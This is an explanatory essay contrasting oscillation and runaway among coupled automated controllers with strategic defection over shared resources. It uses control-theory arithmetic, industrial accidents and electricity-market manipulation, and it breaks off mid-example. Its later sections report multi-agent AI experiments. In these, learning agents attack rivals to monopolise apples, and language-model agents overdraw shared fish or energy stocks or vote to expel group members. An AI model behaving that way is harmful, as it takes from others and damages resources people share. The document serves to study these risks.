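# Instability among interacting automated controllers, and how it differs from strategic defection

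## Two ways in which automated controllers can harm a shared system

Automated controllers run much of our everyday infrastructure. Software in power plants adjusts output to keep the grid's frequency steady, routers choose paths for internet traffic, programs on individual computers decide how fast to send data, and cloud services add or remove servers as demand changes. Few of these controllers work alone. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), a survey of AI in network control, gives the example of a sudden rise in traffic. A routing controller diverts the traffic, a cloud controller allocates servers and a radio controller adjusts capacity, and each action changes the conditions the other controllers observe.

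Automated controllers can harm a shared system even when every part works as its designers intended. First, the controllers' combined reactions can oscillate, run away or set off a cascade, though nobody gains from it. Second, each controller can take more of a shared resource than is good for all, because taking more serves its own objective. Researchers usually study oscillation and runaway with control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with feedback, and overuse with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

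### Controllers, feedback and delay

A controller is a device or program that measures a system and acts on it to bring a quantity towards a target. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the example of a household thermostat on a morning when it is 50°F outside. The thermostat holds the house at 55°F until 6 a.m., when the setting rises to 65°F and the thermostat turns the furnace on. When the room is slightly above 65°F, the thermostat turns the furnace off. Heat leaks out through the walls until the temperature is slightly below the target, and the furnace starts again. The room then keeps cycling around 65°F, but the swing is too small to bother anyone. An oscillation that keeps a steady size in this way, instead of dying away or growing, is called a limit cycle.

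The thermostat works by feedback. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, which accompanies another control textbook, defines feedback as the interaction of two or more systems connected so that each influences the other. The furnace changes the room's temperature, which determines what the furnace does next. A feedback loop is a circuit in which a controller's action changes what it, or another controller, measures next. A loop can therefore run through several controllers even if their designers don't know of one another.

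Gain is how strongly a controller acts for a given error, which is the gap between the target and the measurement. High gain can keep the error small. In the Pearson chapter's worked example, a car with its throttle fixed for 65 miles per hour loses 5 miles per hour on a 1% slope. A cruise control that measures the speed and corrects it with high gain cuts that loss to about a twentieth of a mile per hour. But the calculation ignores the time the car takes to respond. According to the chapter, once time is taken into account, too much gain can make the response worse or even unstable. The squeal of a public-address system is an example of this effect. The microphone picks up sound from the loudspeaker, the amplifier makes it louder, and the microphone picks up the louder sound again.

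Delay makes strong correction dangerous. The loop delay is the time between an action and the moment its effect shows in the measurements. Take a heating and cooling unit that, once a minute, removes a fraction *k* of the error it measures, in a room that neither gains nor loses heat otherwise. With an up-to-date measurement, *k* = 1 is ideal, and a room 4 degrees too cold reaches its target in one step. Now let the measurement lag by one step, so that

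next error = present error − *k* × previous error.

Suppose the room has been 4 degrees too cold for some time when the unit starts. With *k* = 1, it still reaches the target after one step. But its delayed reading shows the room as 4 degrees too cold, so it adds another 4 degrees of heat. The errors run 4, 0, −4, −4, 0, 4, 4 and keep swinging by the same amount. With *k* = 0.5, they run 4, 2, 0, −1, −1, −0.5, 0 and fade out. With *k* = 1.5, they run 4, −2, −8, −5, 7, 14.5 and keep growing until the unit reaches its maximum output or something breaks. Damping is whatever makes an oscillation die away, and here the lower gain provides it. Removing the delay would also work.

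Controllers that each settle when alone can fail to settle together. Matzke and Challet (2008), in *Taking a shower in Youth Hostels*, modelled this problem in shared showers. When hot water runs short, a bather who adjusts one tap changes the temperature of every other shower, and the other bathers retune in turn. Nobody in the model profits from anyone else's discomfort. If all the bathers like the same temperature, a single tap setting would satisfy everyone, but it is hard to find because the water becomes more sensitive to the taps as the number of bathers grows. With 20 bathers who like their water midway between cold and hot, a small turn of all the taps together shifts the temperature five times as far as the same turn would for a bather with hot water to spare. Adding bathers in effect raises the loop's gain, even if each bather reacts no more strongly than before.

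### A shared reservoir

Thermostats can also do harm without any oscillation. In *Social Dilemmas*, a review of psychological research on cooperation, Dawes (1980) describes households in a fuel shortage. A household that turns its thermostat down suffers the cold and saves too little fuel to make a difference, but if every household keeps its thermostat high, the fuel may run out and all of them freeze. Each thermostat works correctly, and the harm comes from the settings people choose.

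Dawes defines a social dilemma by two conditions. Each party does better by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do, and all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. To defect is to serve oneself at the others' expense.

A small example meets both conditions. Two users share a reservoir, and an automatic pump acts for each. On any day a pump can draw one unit of water or leave it. A unit is worth 3 to the user who draws it, but the lower water level costs each of the two users 2. The drawer therefore gains 1, the other user loses 2, and the pair together lose 1. The payoffs to one user are these:

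| | The other pump leaves the water | The other pump draws |
|---|---|---|
| **This pump leaves the water** | 0 | −2 |
| **This pump draws** | 1 | −1 |

A party's best response is the action that serves it best, given what the others are doing. Drawing brings 1 instead of 0 if the other pump leaves the water, and −1 instead of −2 if the other pump draws, so it is the best response in either case. Both pumps therefore draw, and each user ends up with −1, though both could have had 0 if neither had drawn. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that every party's action is a best response to the others'. Dawes calls such an equilibrium "deficient", since there is another outcome that everyone would prefer.

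The pumps face the same payoffs every day, so they draw every day, and water use stays at two units a day without oscillating. The example assumes that the pumps cannot influence each other's later choices, which puts each one closer to the position of one user among thousands. Two parties who meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other, and Dawes cites work showing that the dilemma may disappear when players can influence each other's later choices.

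### Telling the two harms apart

Dynamic instability is harm caused by how coupled controllers react to one another over time, through oscillation, runaway or cascade. Strategic defection is harm caused by a party pursuing its own objective at the others' expense, when all would do better if they all held back. Defection doesn't require cunning, so a pump that follows a fixed rule counts as defecting if the rule serves its owner in this way.

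*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction. It separates miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate. It lists "destabilising dynamics" separately, as a risk factor largely independent of the agents' incentives. It also notes that game theory tends to study equilibria and how desirable they are, which is a limited way to study agents that keep adapting to one another. The equilibrium is the problem in the reservoir, whereas the problem in the overheated room is that the system never settles.

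Two tests help to sort real cases. The shared-objective test is whether the harm would remain if all the controllers pursued the same objective. If it would, defection is not needed to explain the harm. The retuning test is whether the harm would stop if only gains, delays or timing changed, and not the objectives. If it would, someone could end the harm by adjusting the dynamics alone.

Both tests indicate that the harm in the reservoir example comes from defection. If each pump is set to maximize the pair's total payoff instead of its owner's, a draw counts as −1, so neither pump draws and the harm disappears. If the pumps keep their original objectives and are only retuned, the harm remains. They can check the water level every second or every hour, respond sharply or gently, and use fresh or stale readings, but each pump still draws because drawing still increases its owner's payoff.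 A charge of more than 1 on each unit drawn would help, because it would change the payoffs, even with the timing unchanged.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), a design for computer systems run by many automated agents, describes by contrast a hypothetical case of dynamic instability without strategic defection. A security agent mistakes a legitimate surge in traffic for an attack and filters it. A capacity agent detects the fall in traffic and releases servers. The security agent then lets the held-back traffic through to a system that now has less capacity to handle it. Both agents belong to one organisation and share an objective, but this does not prevent the failure. The proposed remedy is a form of retuning called hysteresis, which leaves a gap between the condition that triggers an action and the condition that reverses it.

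Sometimes the shared-objective test and the retuning test give different results. In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) built a mobile network in which a program protecting response times and a program saving energy pushed a shared allocation back and forth. An arbiter that enforced minimum waits and a few other checks largely stopped this without changing either program's aim. Giving both programs the same aim would presumably have stopped it too. The shared-objective test therefore points to the conflict of aims, while the retuning test shows that changing the dynamics is enough to control the problem, and the two results are compatible.

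Some harms fit neither description. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Models without this special training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specially trained pair failed in 31 of 40. The two drivers had the same goal, so defection does not explain the failures. But changing the gain or delay would not make them pull to the same side either. A harm that occurs among controllers with a shared objective is therefore not necessarily a case of dynamic instability, and the retuning test is needed to establish whether it is.

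### The disagreement

It is still an open question whether instability or defection is more likely when automated infrastructure systems interact, and the answer changes what engineers should test and what regulators should govern. If instability is more likely, testing a controller on its own shows rather little about how it will behave in a shared system. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026), the mathematical condition for stability depends jointly on how fast agents adapt, how long the delays are and how often settings switch. When different agents hold those quantities, no single agent can in general verify the condition. Engineers would then need to test controllers together, and rules would cover gains, waiting times and the timing of updates. If defection is more likely, engineers would need to test whether a controller takes more than its share when it benefits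 from doing so, and rules would cover charges, quotas and monitoring. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, also distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from systems that several organisations share. A single organisation can change any of its agents, but when several share a system, none can change every agent, and new failures arise from "misaligned incentives".

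There are three main views on which harm is more likely. The first is that unstable interaction is more likely, since it can arise among controllers whose owners want the same thing. The second is that conflicting interests are the more likely harm. This view draws on the theory of social dilemmas and on experiments with learning agents in gridworlds, which are simple simulated worlds of squares and turns. The third is that nobody can separate the two, because the controllers' objectives help determine how they react to one another.

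## The view that unstable interaction is the likelier harm

The case for this view starts with a simple calculation. At each step, a controller measures an error *e* without delay and subtracts *k* times that error, so the next error is (1 − *k*)*e*. The error shrinks if 1 − *k* is between −1 and 1, which means *k* is between 0 and 2. With *k* = 1.2, the controller overshoots by less each time. A first error of 10 becomes −2, then 0.4, then −0.08.

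Now suppose a second controller has the same gain and target, and neither controller takes account of the other. Each measures an error of 10 and corrects by 12, so the error becomes −14. Both then correct in the opposite direction, and the next two errors are 19.6 and −27.4. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − 2*k*, or −1.4, and the swings grow until the equipment reaches its maximum output.

By both tests from the previous section, this is dynamic instability. The controllers already share an objective, so defection cannot explain the harm. Halving each gain to 0.6 would remove the instability, because the pair would then act exactly like one controller with *k* = 1.2. Making the controllers take turns would also work. The first controller would bring the error from 10 to −2, and the second, after taking a new measurement, would bring it to 0.4.

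When *n* identical controllers act at once, each step multiplies the error by 1 − *nk*, so the error shrinks only if *k* is below 2/*n*. At *k* = 0.3, six controllers multiply the error by −0.8 at each step, so it shrinks toward zero. Adding a seventh identical controller changes the multiplier to −1.1, and the swings grow.

Delay tightens the limit. If every controller works from a measurement one step old, then

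next error = present error − *nk* × previous error.

To find out whether a disturbance dies away, try errors that change by a constant factor *z* at each step, so that they run 1, *z*, *z*². Putting these into the rule gives *z*² = *z* − *nk*, or

*z*² − *z* + *nk* = 0.

The disturbance dies away if both solutions are smaller than 1 in size. When *nk* is no more than a quarter, both are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the error fades without oscillating. When *nk* is larger, the solutions are a pair of complex numbers, which describe an oscillation. They have the same size and their product is *nk*, so each has size √(*nk*). The oscillation grows or shrinks by that factor at each step. It shrinks only if *nk* is below 1, so *k* must be below 1/*n*. The delayed heating unit in the previous section was exactly at this limit when *k* was 1, so its swings neither grew nor faded.

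| Number of controllers | *k* must be below, without delay | *k* must be below, with one step of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

### Why testing each controller alone misses the fault

The small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966, is a more general result that applies to systems far more complicated than a heated room. It concerns two systems, each stable by itself, that are connected in a loop. Gain here has a broader meaning than before. It is the most by which a system can enlarge a signal that passes through it. If the product of the two gains is less than one, the loop is stable, because a disturbance comes back smaller from every trip around it. Gains of 0.5 and 1.5 meet this condition, since their product is 0.75. If the gains are 0.9 and 1.5, the product is 1.35 and the theorem no longer guarantees stability. The loop may still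 be stable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but someone would have to analyse the whole loop to find out.

Testing one system measures only one of the two gains. In the heating example, a test of a single unit with *k* = 1.2 would correctly show that it settles. The instability comes from *nk* rather than from a defect in the unit, and *n* depends on what other people have installed in the building.

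*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* simulates two control modes that are each stable alone but become unstable when the agent switches between them more often than about once every 1.3 seconds. Adaptation and delay reduce the same safety margin as switching. In one run, the system's natural rate of recovery was 0.609, and the three together reduced it by 0.392, so the system settled. In a run with faster adaptation, longer delay and more frequent switching, the reduction was 5.271 and the system diverged. The margin was negative from the start, before the divergence was visible, so an engineer who knew every term could have predicted the failure. But the formula describes a single agent, and extending it to several remains future work.

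Controllers designed separately can still be stable together. *Parameterization of Retrofit Controllers* (2019) considers large networks in which several designers add controllers independently, and defines a retrofit controller as one that keeps the whole system stable in any environment where it was stable before the controller was added. The heating units don't meet this definition, and no fixed *k* would, however small, because the existing controllers might already use nearly all of the permitted total of 2. A controller has to be designed specifically to provide this guarantee, and performing well in its own test doesn't show that it does.

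### From a possible harm to a likely one

The arithmetic proves that instability can arise without conflict, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The argument that instability is the likelier harm therefore relies on three further premises: instability needs no motive, different teams design the parts and rarely test them together, and automation keeps adding loops and making them faster.

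*Icebergs in the Clouds* (Ford 2012) gives a hypothetical example of two control loops that would each settle alone but become unstable together. An application company rents two virtual servers from a cloud provider. The company's load balancer compares the servers' response times every minute and shifts traffic towards the less busy one. The provider also adjusts its processors once a minute, speeding up busy ones and slowing down idle ones to save power. When server 1 is slightly busier than server 2, the load balancer moves traffic away just as the provider speeds server 1 up. Server 1 is then underloaded by more than it had been overloaded, so both loops react more strongly in the other direction. Soon all the traffic is swinging between the two servers, and the system has lost half its capacity. Neither firm gains from this, and it happens because their engineers happened to choose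 similar periods for the two loops.

Control theory offers ways to stabilise interacting loops, but Ford notes that most of them assume one engineer or company can describe all the loops. Cloud providers keep their allocation methods secret from competitors. They therefore hide their loops out of self-interest, but this secrecy does not cause the swing, so it is not defection. Ford describes his example as perhaps contrived and his evidence as informal and anecdotal.

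Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, bases a similar argument on real accidents. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes a chemical reactor in England in which a computer controlled both the catalyst and the cooling water. The programmers had been told to make the computer leave every control as it was and sound an alarm if a fault occurred. A sensor once reported low oil in a gearbox when the catalyst was already in the reactor and the computer had only just begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and held the water at its low rate, and the reactor overheated and released its contents into the atmosphere. Every part, including the software, had worked as specified. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, so an engineer can measure a valve's reliability on its own but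 cannot judge its safety without considering the system around it.

More than twenty years later, Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), writes that interactions among parts that all work as designed are becoming a more common and important cause of losses. Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. During a restart, the operators warmed a reactor with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. It did react, and produced gas. An automatic protection system closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas. The operators had no reading of how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was starting too slowly, so they added heat. The reactor exploded even though the protective devices did what their designers intended.

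Leveson also reports a comparison that bears on whether reviewers catch such interactions in advance. According to the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the traditional way to handle complexity is to break a system into components and examine each in isolation. The process industry usually reviews plants with a hazard and operability study, which looks for ways a plant could deviate from its intended operation. An expert team studied a fertilizer plant's carbon dioxide removal system this way before it opened and recommended 436 actions. The team still missed a flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire, and did not adequately consider interactions between multiple controllers. Another team used STPA, a method that maps a system's control loops, and anticipated the causes with less than half the people and time. Although STPA grew out of Leveson's own theory and the comparison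 covers only one plant, the case shows that a thorough expert review can miss this kind of fault.

Leveson's category is broader than dynamic instability. The English reactor had a single computer, and nothing in it oscillated. A change of timing would still have prevented the accident, since the software should always have opened the water valve before the catalyst valve. In other cases, no retuning of gains or delays would have helped. Before an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, the pilot had switched off his flight director, part of the aircraft's automated guidance, and assumed that the co-pilot would do the same. The co-pilot left his on, which put the aircraft in the wrong descent mode. Both men wanted to land safely. Such accidents support the claim that harm needs no motive, but they don't show that oscillation or runaway is common.

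### Tight coupling

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, came to the subject through the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) defines a "normal accident" as one in which everyone tries hard to play safe, but two or more failures interact in a way nobody expected because the system is complex. The damage spreads because the system is tightly coupled, meaning that a change in one part rapidly affects many others.

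Coupling can make the heating units unstable. Suppose two units, each with *k* = 1.2, are in adjoining rooms, and a share *c* of each unit's effect reaches the other room. If both rooms start with the same error, each step multiplies it by 1 − *k*(1 + *c*). When half the effect reaches the other room, the multiplier is −0.8 and the temperatures settle. When more than two-thirds does, the swings grow. Better insulation between the rooms would end the problem without any change to the controllers.

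Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, recommend decoupling of this kind. They attribute the safety of air traffic control to it, since the system divides the airspace into sectors, limits contact between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers can correct mistakes in time. They therefore reject Perrow's conclusion that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable. They also disagree that such accidents must begin with a failure, because working parts can interact dangerously too.

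Some of Perrow's examples don't support the view that instability is likelier. He blames the disasters at Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima on management failures, which complexity and coupling aided but did not cause. Fukushima's owner, TEPCO, admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Perrow writes that before the 2008 financial crisis, firms disregarded years of warnings because they were making so much money. When a company neglects safety at the public's expense, its conduct is closer to defection than to two thermostats overcorrecting, although the company is not necessarily in a social dilemma.

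### The missing comparison

None of these writers claims that instability is likelier than defection. When Leveson says that interactions are becoming more important, she is comparing them with component failures. Mogul, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, expects unwanted behaviour of this kind to increase as software systems grow and connect, but he does not compare it with defection. According to *Book Review*, an assessment of Perrow's work, Perrow excludes the main harms of burning fossil fuels because they are diffuse and happen by design. The overuse of a shared atmosphere is a standard example of a social dilemma, so a list of accidents that omits it cannot show which kind of harm is more common.

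The nearest thing to a measurement is Leplat's study of the steel industry, which Leveson cites. Leplat found that 67% of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas of "co-activity", where two parties act on the same thing, although these were only a small percentage of all areas. But the figure concerns workplaces staffed by people, and it doesn't separate confusion from conflict. At one iron and steel plant, a signal between the blast furnace and transport departments stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to fix it. Perhaps neither knew whose job it was, or perhaps each hoped to avoid the work. Leveson's STPA method would not distinguish these explanations either, because it deliberately treats intentional and unintentional causes alike.

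The claim that unstable interaction is likelier is therefore an inference from the premises. Instability needs only overlapping loops and enough total gain, while defection needs conflicting interests, a profitable way to act on them, and an owner or controller that finds it. The inference is reasonable but weak, because a harm with more preconditions can still be more common if those preconditions are easy to meet. Firms that share infrastructure often have conflicting interests, and even a simple pump can defect. Ford's oscillation also needs two loops with similar periods to synchronize.

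Even if unstable interaction is the likelier harm, it may be a small one. Rushby observes in *Emergent Misbehavior* that Mogul's examples mostly involve losses of performance and fairness, with few outright failures.

### Whether the record is biased

Thermostats and older power-plant controllers could not look for ways to exploit one another. If most past trouble among controllers was instability, that may be because these controllers could cause little else. In that case, the record would be weak evidence about agents that can plan.

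This objection is right about scheming by the controllers themselves. But their owners have always been able to scheme, and could write a greedy rule into the software, as the owners of the reservoir pumps did. Where owners had the motive and the means, as in internet routing and congestion control, the record is a fair test of how often they did so. Experiments with automated agents are needed to find out how often a controller would discover a profitable tactic that its owner had never considered, because the record cannot show this.

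The same new abilities can also make instability worse. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* describes how an agent can choose the option that looks best at every moment and still destabilise the system by switching too often. Leveson expects AI to make work harder for plant operators, who increasingly supervise automated controllers instead of running the process directly. More capable controllers could therefore raise the risks of both instability and strategic defection, and the record of simpler controllers cannot show which risk will rise faster.

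Counts taken from accident reports will partly reflect what the investigators were looking for. Leveson notes that an investigation meant to assign blame often stops when it reaches someone suitable to blame. Such an investigation would tend to miss instability, while an engineer looking for faulty feedback might overlook a motive.

### Whether engineers would soon tune it away

Oscillations are easy to notice, and engineers know how to stop them. Ford concedes that developers might quickly detect and fix the fault in his example. Overuse, like that of the reservoir, can continue unnoticed for years. If engineers usually remove an oscillation within hours, instability could be more frequent than overuse and still do less damage.

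Seeing an instability helps only if there is time to act on it. In the two-controller example, the error grows about tenfold in seven steps. At one step a minute, as in Ford's cloud, an operator has about seven minutes to respond. At a hundred steps a second, the same growth takes less than a tenth of a second, so only another automatic device could intervene in time.

An unstable combination can also go unnoticed for a long time. Six controllers with *k* = 0.3 are stable until someone installs a seventh. Ford's two loops may run normally until their clocks drift into alignment. He worries about combinations that behave well "almost all of the time" and then fail disastrously, like the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which oscillated in the wind until it collapsed in 1940. Ordinary testing would find and remove the frequent oscillations but miss the rare ones.

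When trouble appears, the people who see it may not be able to find the cause. The application company in Ford's example would notice its traffic swinging but wouldn't know that the provider was changing the processors' speed. The provider would see load rising and falling but have no reason to suspect its own power manager. Either company could stop the oscillation by changing its own period, if it knew the period was the problem.

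Some remedies add controllers. Leveson notes that a common response to delay is to pass control down to lower levels, which receive information sooner. In the calculation above, removing one step of delay doubles the number of controllers a system can tolerate at a given gain. Delegation that removes one step therefore makes the system less stable if it more than doubles the number of controllers acting on the same quantity.

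The objection is strongest where one organisation runs every loop, sees the oscillation often and can change any setting, and weaker where several organisations share a system and the dangerous combination is rare. Power grids offer a way to check how much serious harm engineers fail to prevent, because many companies operate them jointly and they have a long history of oscillations.

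## The view that conflicting interests are the likelier harm

People who hold the second view point out that the owners of automated controllers often want different things. Competing firms share transmission lines, servers and network links, and each firm sets its controllers to serve its own customers. Every firm has a reason to help stop an oscillation, but a firm that takes too much of a shared resource has a reason to continue. Reid and colleagues add that parties who respect a shared resource soon get less of it than those who don't, so competition discourages restraint. Better engineering may not help, because a more capable controller may be better at taking more than its owner's share.

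A fishing lake shows how the incentive works. Suppose five firms fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. Together they can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each. One month, one firm catches 11 tons while the others catch 10. The remaining 49 tons grow to 98. To refill the lake, the firms must leave 50 tons, so they can catch only 48 the next month. If they share the loss of 2 tons equally, the firm that overfished has gained 1 ton and lost 0.4, while the other four have lost 1.6 tons between them.

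A sole owner would gain 1 ton and lose 2, so it would hold back. With *n* firms, each bears 2/*n* tons of the loss, so a firm gains from the extra ton whenever more than two firms share the lake. The calculation assumes that the other firms don't retaliate. Reid and colleagues note that users can sustain a shared resource if they have monitoring, enforceable quotas and graduated penalties. The view therefore also depends on the claim that automated systems often lack such arrangements.

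### Learning agents in gridworlds

In 2017, two teams at the AI company DeepMind studied whether software agents would learn to defect without being programmed to. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents in two gridworlds. The agents used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, and each treated the other as part of its surroundings.

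In the first game, Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and every apple grows back after a fixed time. An agent can also fire a beam at its rival. Two hits remove the rival for a while but earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. The researchers varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed out. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often where apples were scarce or removals were long. When apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, even agents that gave great weight to future rewards did not learn to attack.

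In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf nearby earns a reward, which is larger for a joint capture than for a solo one. The wolves hunted together more often as the bonus for a joint capture grew.

The team then checked whether these games were social dilemmas. They matched peaceful and aggressive agents from the Gathering experiments against one another and recorded the average scores in a payoff table. Most of the settings that qualified as dilemmas had the same structure as the reservoir example, in which each party does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

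Leibo and colleagues also tested larger neural networks, which can learn more complicated behaviour. The larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. In Gathering, aiming at a rival is harder to learn than picking apples, whereas in Wolfpack hunting together is the harder skill. More capable controllers will therefore not always defect more, because the effect of capability depends partly on whether defection or cooperation is harder to carry out.

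Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied a stock of apples that agents could destroy by overharvesting. An apple is more likely to grow back if other apples are nearby. The chance at each step is 10% with more than four apples nearby and 1% with one or two. With none, the apple never grows back during that game. A single agent on a small map learned to harvest without exhausting the apples.

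Groups of agents did worse. For about the first 900 games of training they wandered clumsily and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became so good at harvesting that they emptied the orchard about halfway through each game. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when they moved at random. After about 1,500 games the stock began to recover, but only because the agents had learned to attack one another with a beam that removed any agent it hit for 25 steps, so fewer agents were harvesting at any time. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents used the orchard much less sustainably.

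Comparing one agent with many resembles the shared-objective test, since a single agent has nobody to compete with. But the researchers also changed the map and the number of harvesters. A cleaner test would have kept the whole group and rewarded every agent for the group's total harvest.

### Language models and shared resources

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, gave the fishing problem to language models. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents fish the lake described above for up to 12 months, and the stock collapses for good if it falls below 5 tons. Each month the agents choose their catches privately and then discuss them. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to a pasture and a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo at 40%. Most of the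 other models never succeeded.

Selfishness did make things worse. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer instructed to maximize its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare, GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. But they attribute most of the failures to poor foresight. A one-sentence reminder of how much the agents could take without shrinking the stock lengthened survival by an average of four months, though it didn't change anyone's incentives. When asked to choose a catch on their own, the models chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. An agent that empties the lake by miscalculating is not defecting, because it harms itself along with everyone else.

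A later experiment separated selfishness from short-sightedness more carefully. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four agents draw on a shared energy reserve that partly renews itself. They told each agent to protect its own electricity supply, and the agents could neither communicate nor see what the others took. GPT, Gemini and Grok models all preserved the reserve when total demand was no higher than its fastest rate of renewal. When demand was 20% above that rate, the agents' early requests averaged 1.21 times the rate, and the reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7.

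The researchers also calculated that users who cared only about themselves would preserve the reserve if they valued each round's service at 95% of the previous round's. Such users would exhaust it only if they cared much less about the future. The agents behaved like impatient users, so self-interest alone does not explain the damage.

Some conflicts remain even when the agents can make rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) uses a version of GovSim in which agents write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and live under the results. Each agent starves if it cannot obtain 7 units a round from its catch and savings. Across eight models, when the lake could easily feed all five agents, the group lasted 12 rounds without starvation in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75% of runs with them. That difference was not statistically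 significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could no longer feed everyone, the rates were 0% without laws and 2.5% with them.

Two changes each raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%. One let the models reason at length, and they then succeeded by voting to remove members. The other gave the group a stocked treasury, which agents mostly used to support everyone. Without these changes, agents often proposed removing a member but almost always voted the proposal down. The conflict here is partly over who must lose, and fishing less, by any amount, would not have removed it.

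In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that incentives matter. They asked small models from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families to write either selfish or public-spirited strategies for three games and to turn each strategy into code. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher scores. Selfish strategies came to dominate in large groups. The table gives each population's final welfare, on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

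| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a public fund | 65% | 4% |
| Contributing to prevent a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a common stock | 91% | 15% |

Small groups did better partly because some of them consisted entirely of public-spirited strategies, which earned enough that other users copied them. A group of 64 hardly ever consists entirely of such strategies by chance.

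Willis and colleagues also ran groups in which every strategy was public-spirited, which comes close to a shared-objective test. In the common-stock game, these groups did well at every group size when Claude or GPT had written the strategies, so defection explains most of the loss in their selfish groups. But when Gemini had written the strategies, public-spirited groups of 64 reached only 50% of the possible welfare, although no strategy was meant to be selfish.

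Other recent experiments are harder to classify. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "race for compute" in which five agents sharing a server each request more processing power than it can supply to all of them. In Johnson (2026), *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, agents decide at each step whether to use a limited resource. When the resource was scarce, mixing different models and letting the agents learn from rewards both increased overload. But the agents did not know the resource's capacity or how many others wanted it, so even an agent that cared about the group could not have known when to hold back.

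Agents can also underuse a shared resource. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents used a service too little even after receiving correct evidence that it had recovered. They made similar choices because they had all received the same information and reacted to it in similar ways. This loss is not defection, because nobody benefits from an idle service.

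### Manipulated electricity markets

Electricity markets provide evidence from real infrastructure. Power companies submit offers, and software selects the plants that will run. Californian utilities and other buyers spent $2.04 billion on wholesale power in the summer of 1999, and a year later the summer's bill was $8.98 billion. In *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002) compared actual prices with those expected if every generator had sold power whenever the price covered its costs. They attributed 59% of the increase, about $4.1 billion, to market power, which is a seller's ability to push up the price, for example by holding back supply. That estimate also includes losses from confusion and bad judgment. Higher production costs explained 21% of the increase, and the other 20% was extra profit that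 cheaper plants would have earned even in a competitive market.

Investigators also found deliberate manipulation. *Price Manipulation in Western Markets*, a 2003 staff report from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), describes how the power company Reliant bought and sold natural gas in rapid bursts, often many times what it needed. The staff estimated that, without this trading, gas in that market would have cost about $8.54 less per million British thermal units in December 2000. Gas prices helped to set electricity prices. But the staff considered a shortage of supply and a badly designed market to be the root causes of the crisis. FERC's *Western Energy Crisis Settlements* says that manipulation "prolonged and exacerbated" the economic harm. Conflicting interests made the crisis much worse, but drought had already reduced the supply of hydropower.

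A later case shows how a company can profit from the rules of an automated market. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) settled an investigation into a subsidiary of the bank J.P. Morgan, which sold power from several old gas plants. The plants usually cost more to run than the market price of $30 to $35 per megawatt-hour, so the grid operator seldom used them. The first of the 12 bidding strategies that FERC investigated worked as follows:

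1. For the power that a plant produces at its lowest stable output, J.P. Morgan asked about $90 per megawatt-hour. This was twice the plant's estimated cost and the most the rules allowed.
2. For any output above that minimum, it bid −$30, which means it offered to pay the operator to take the power. This lowered the plant's average price enough for the software to select it for the next day. For example, 91 megawatt-hours at $90 and another 91 at −$30 average $30.
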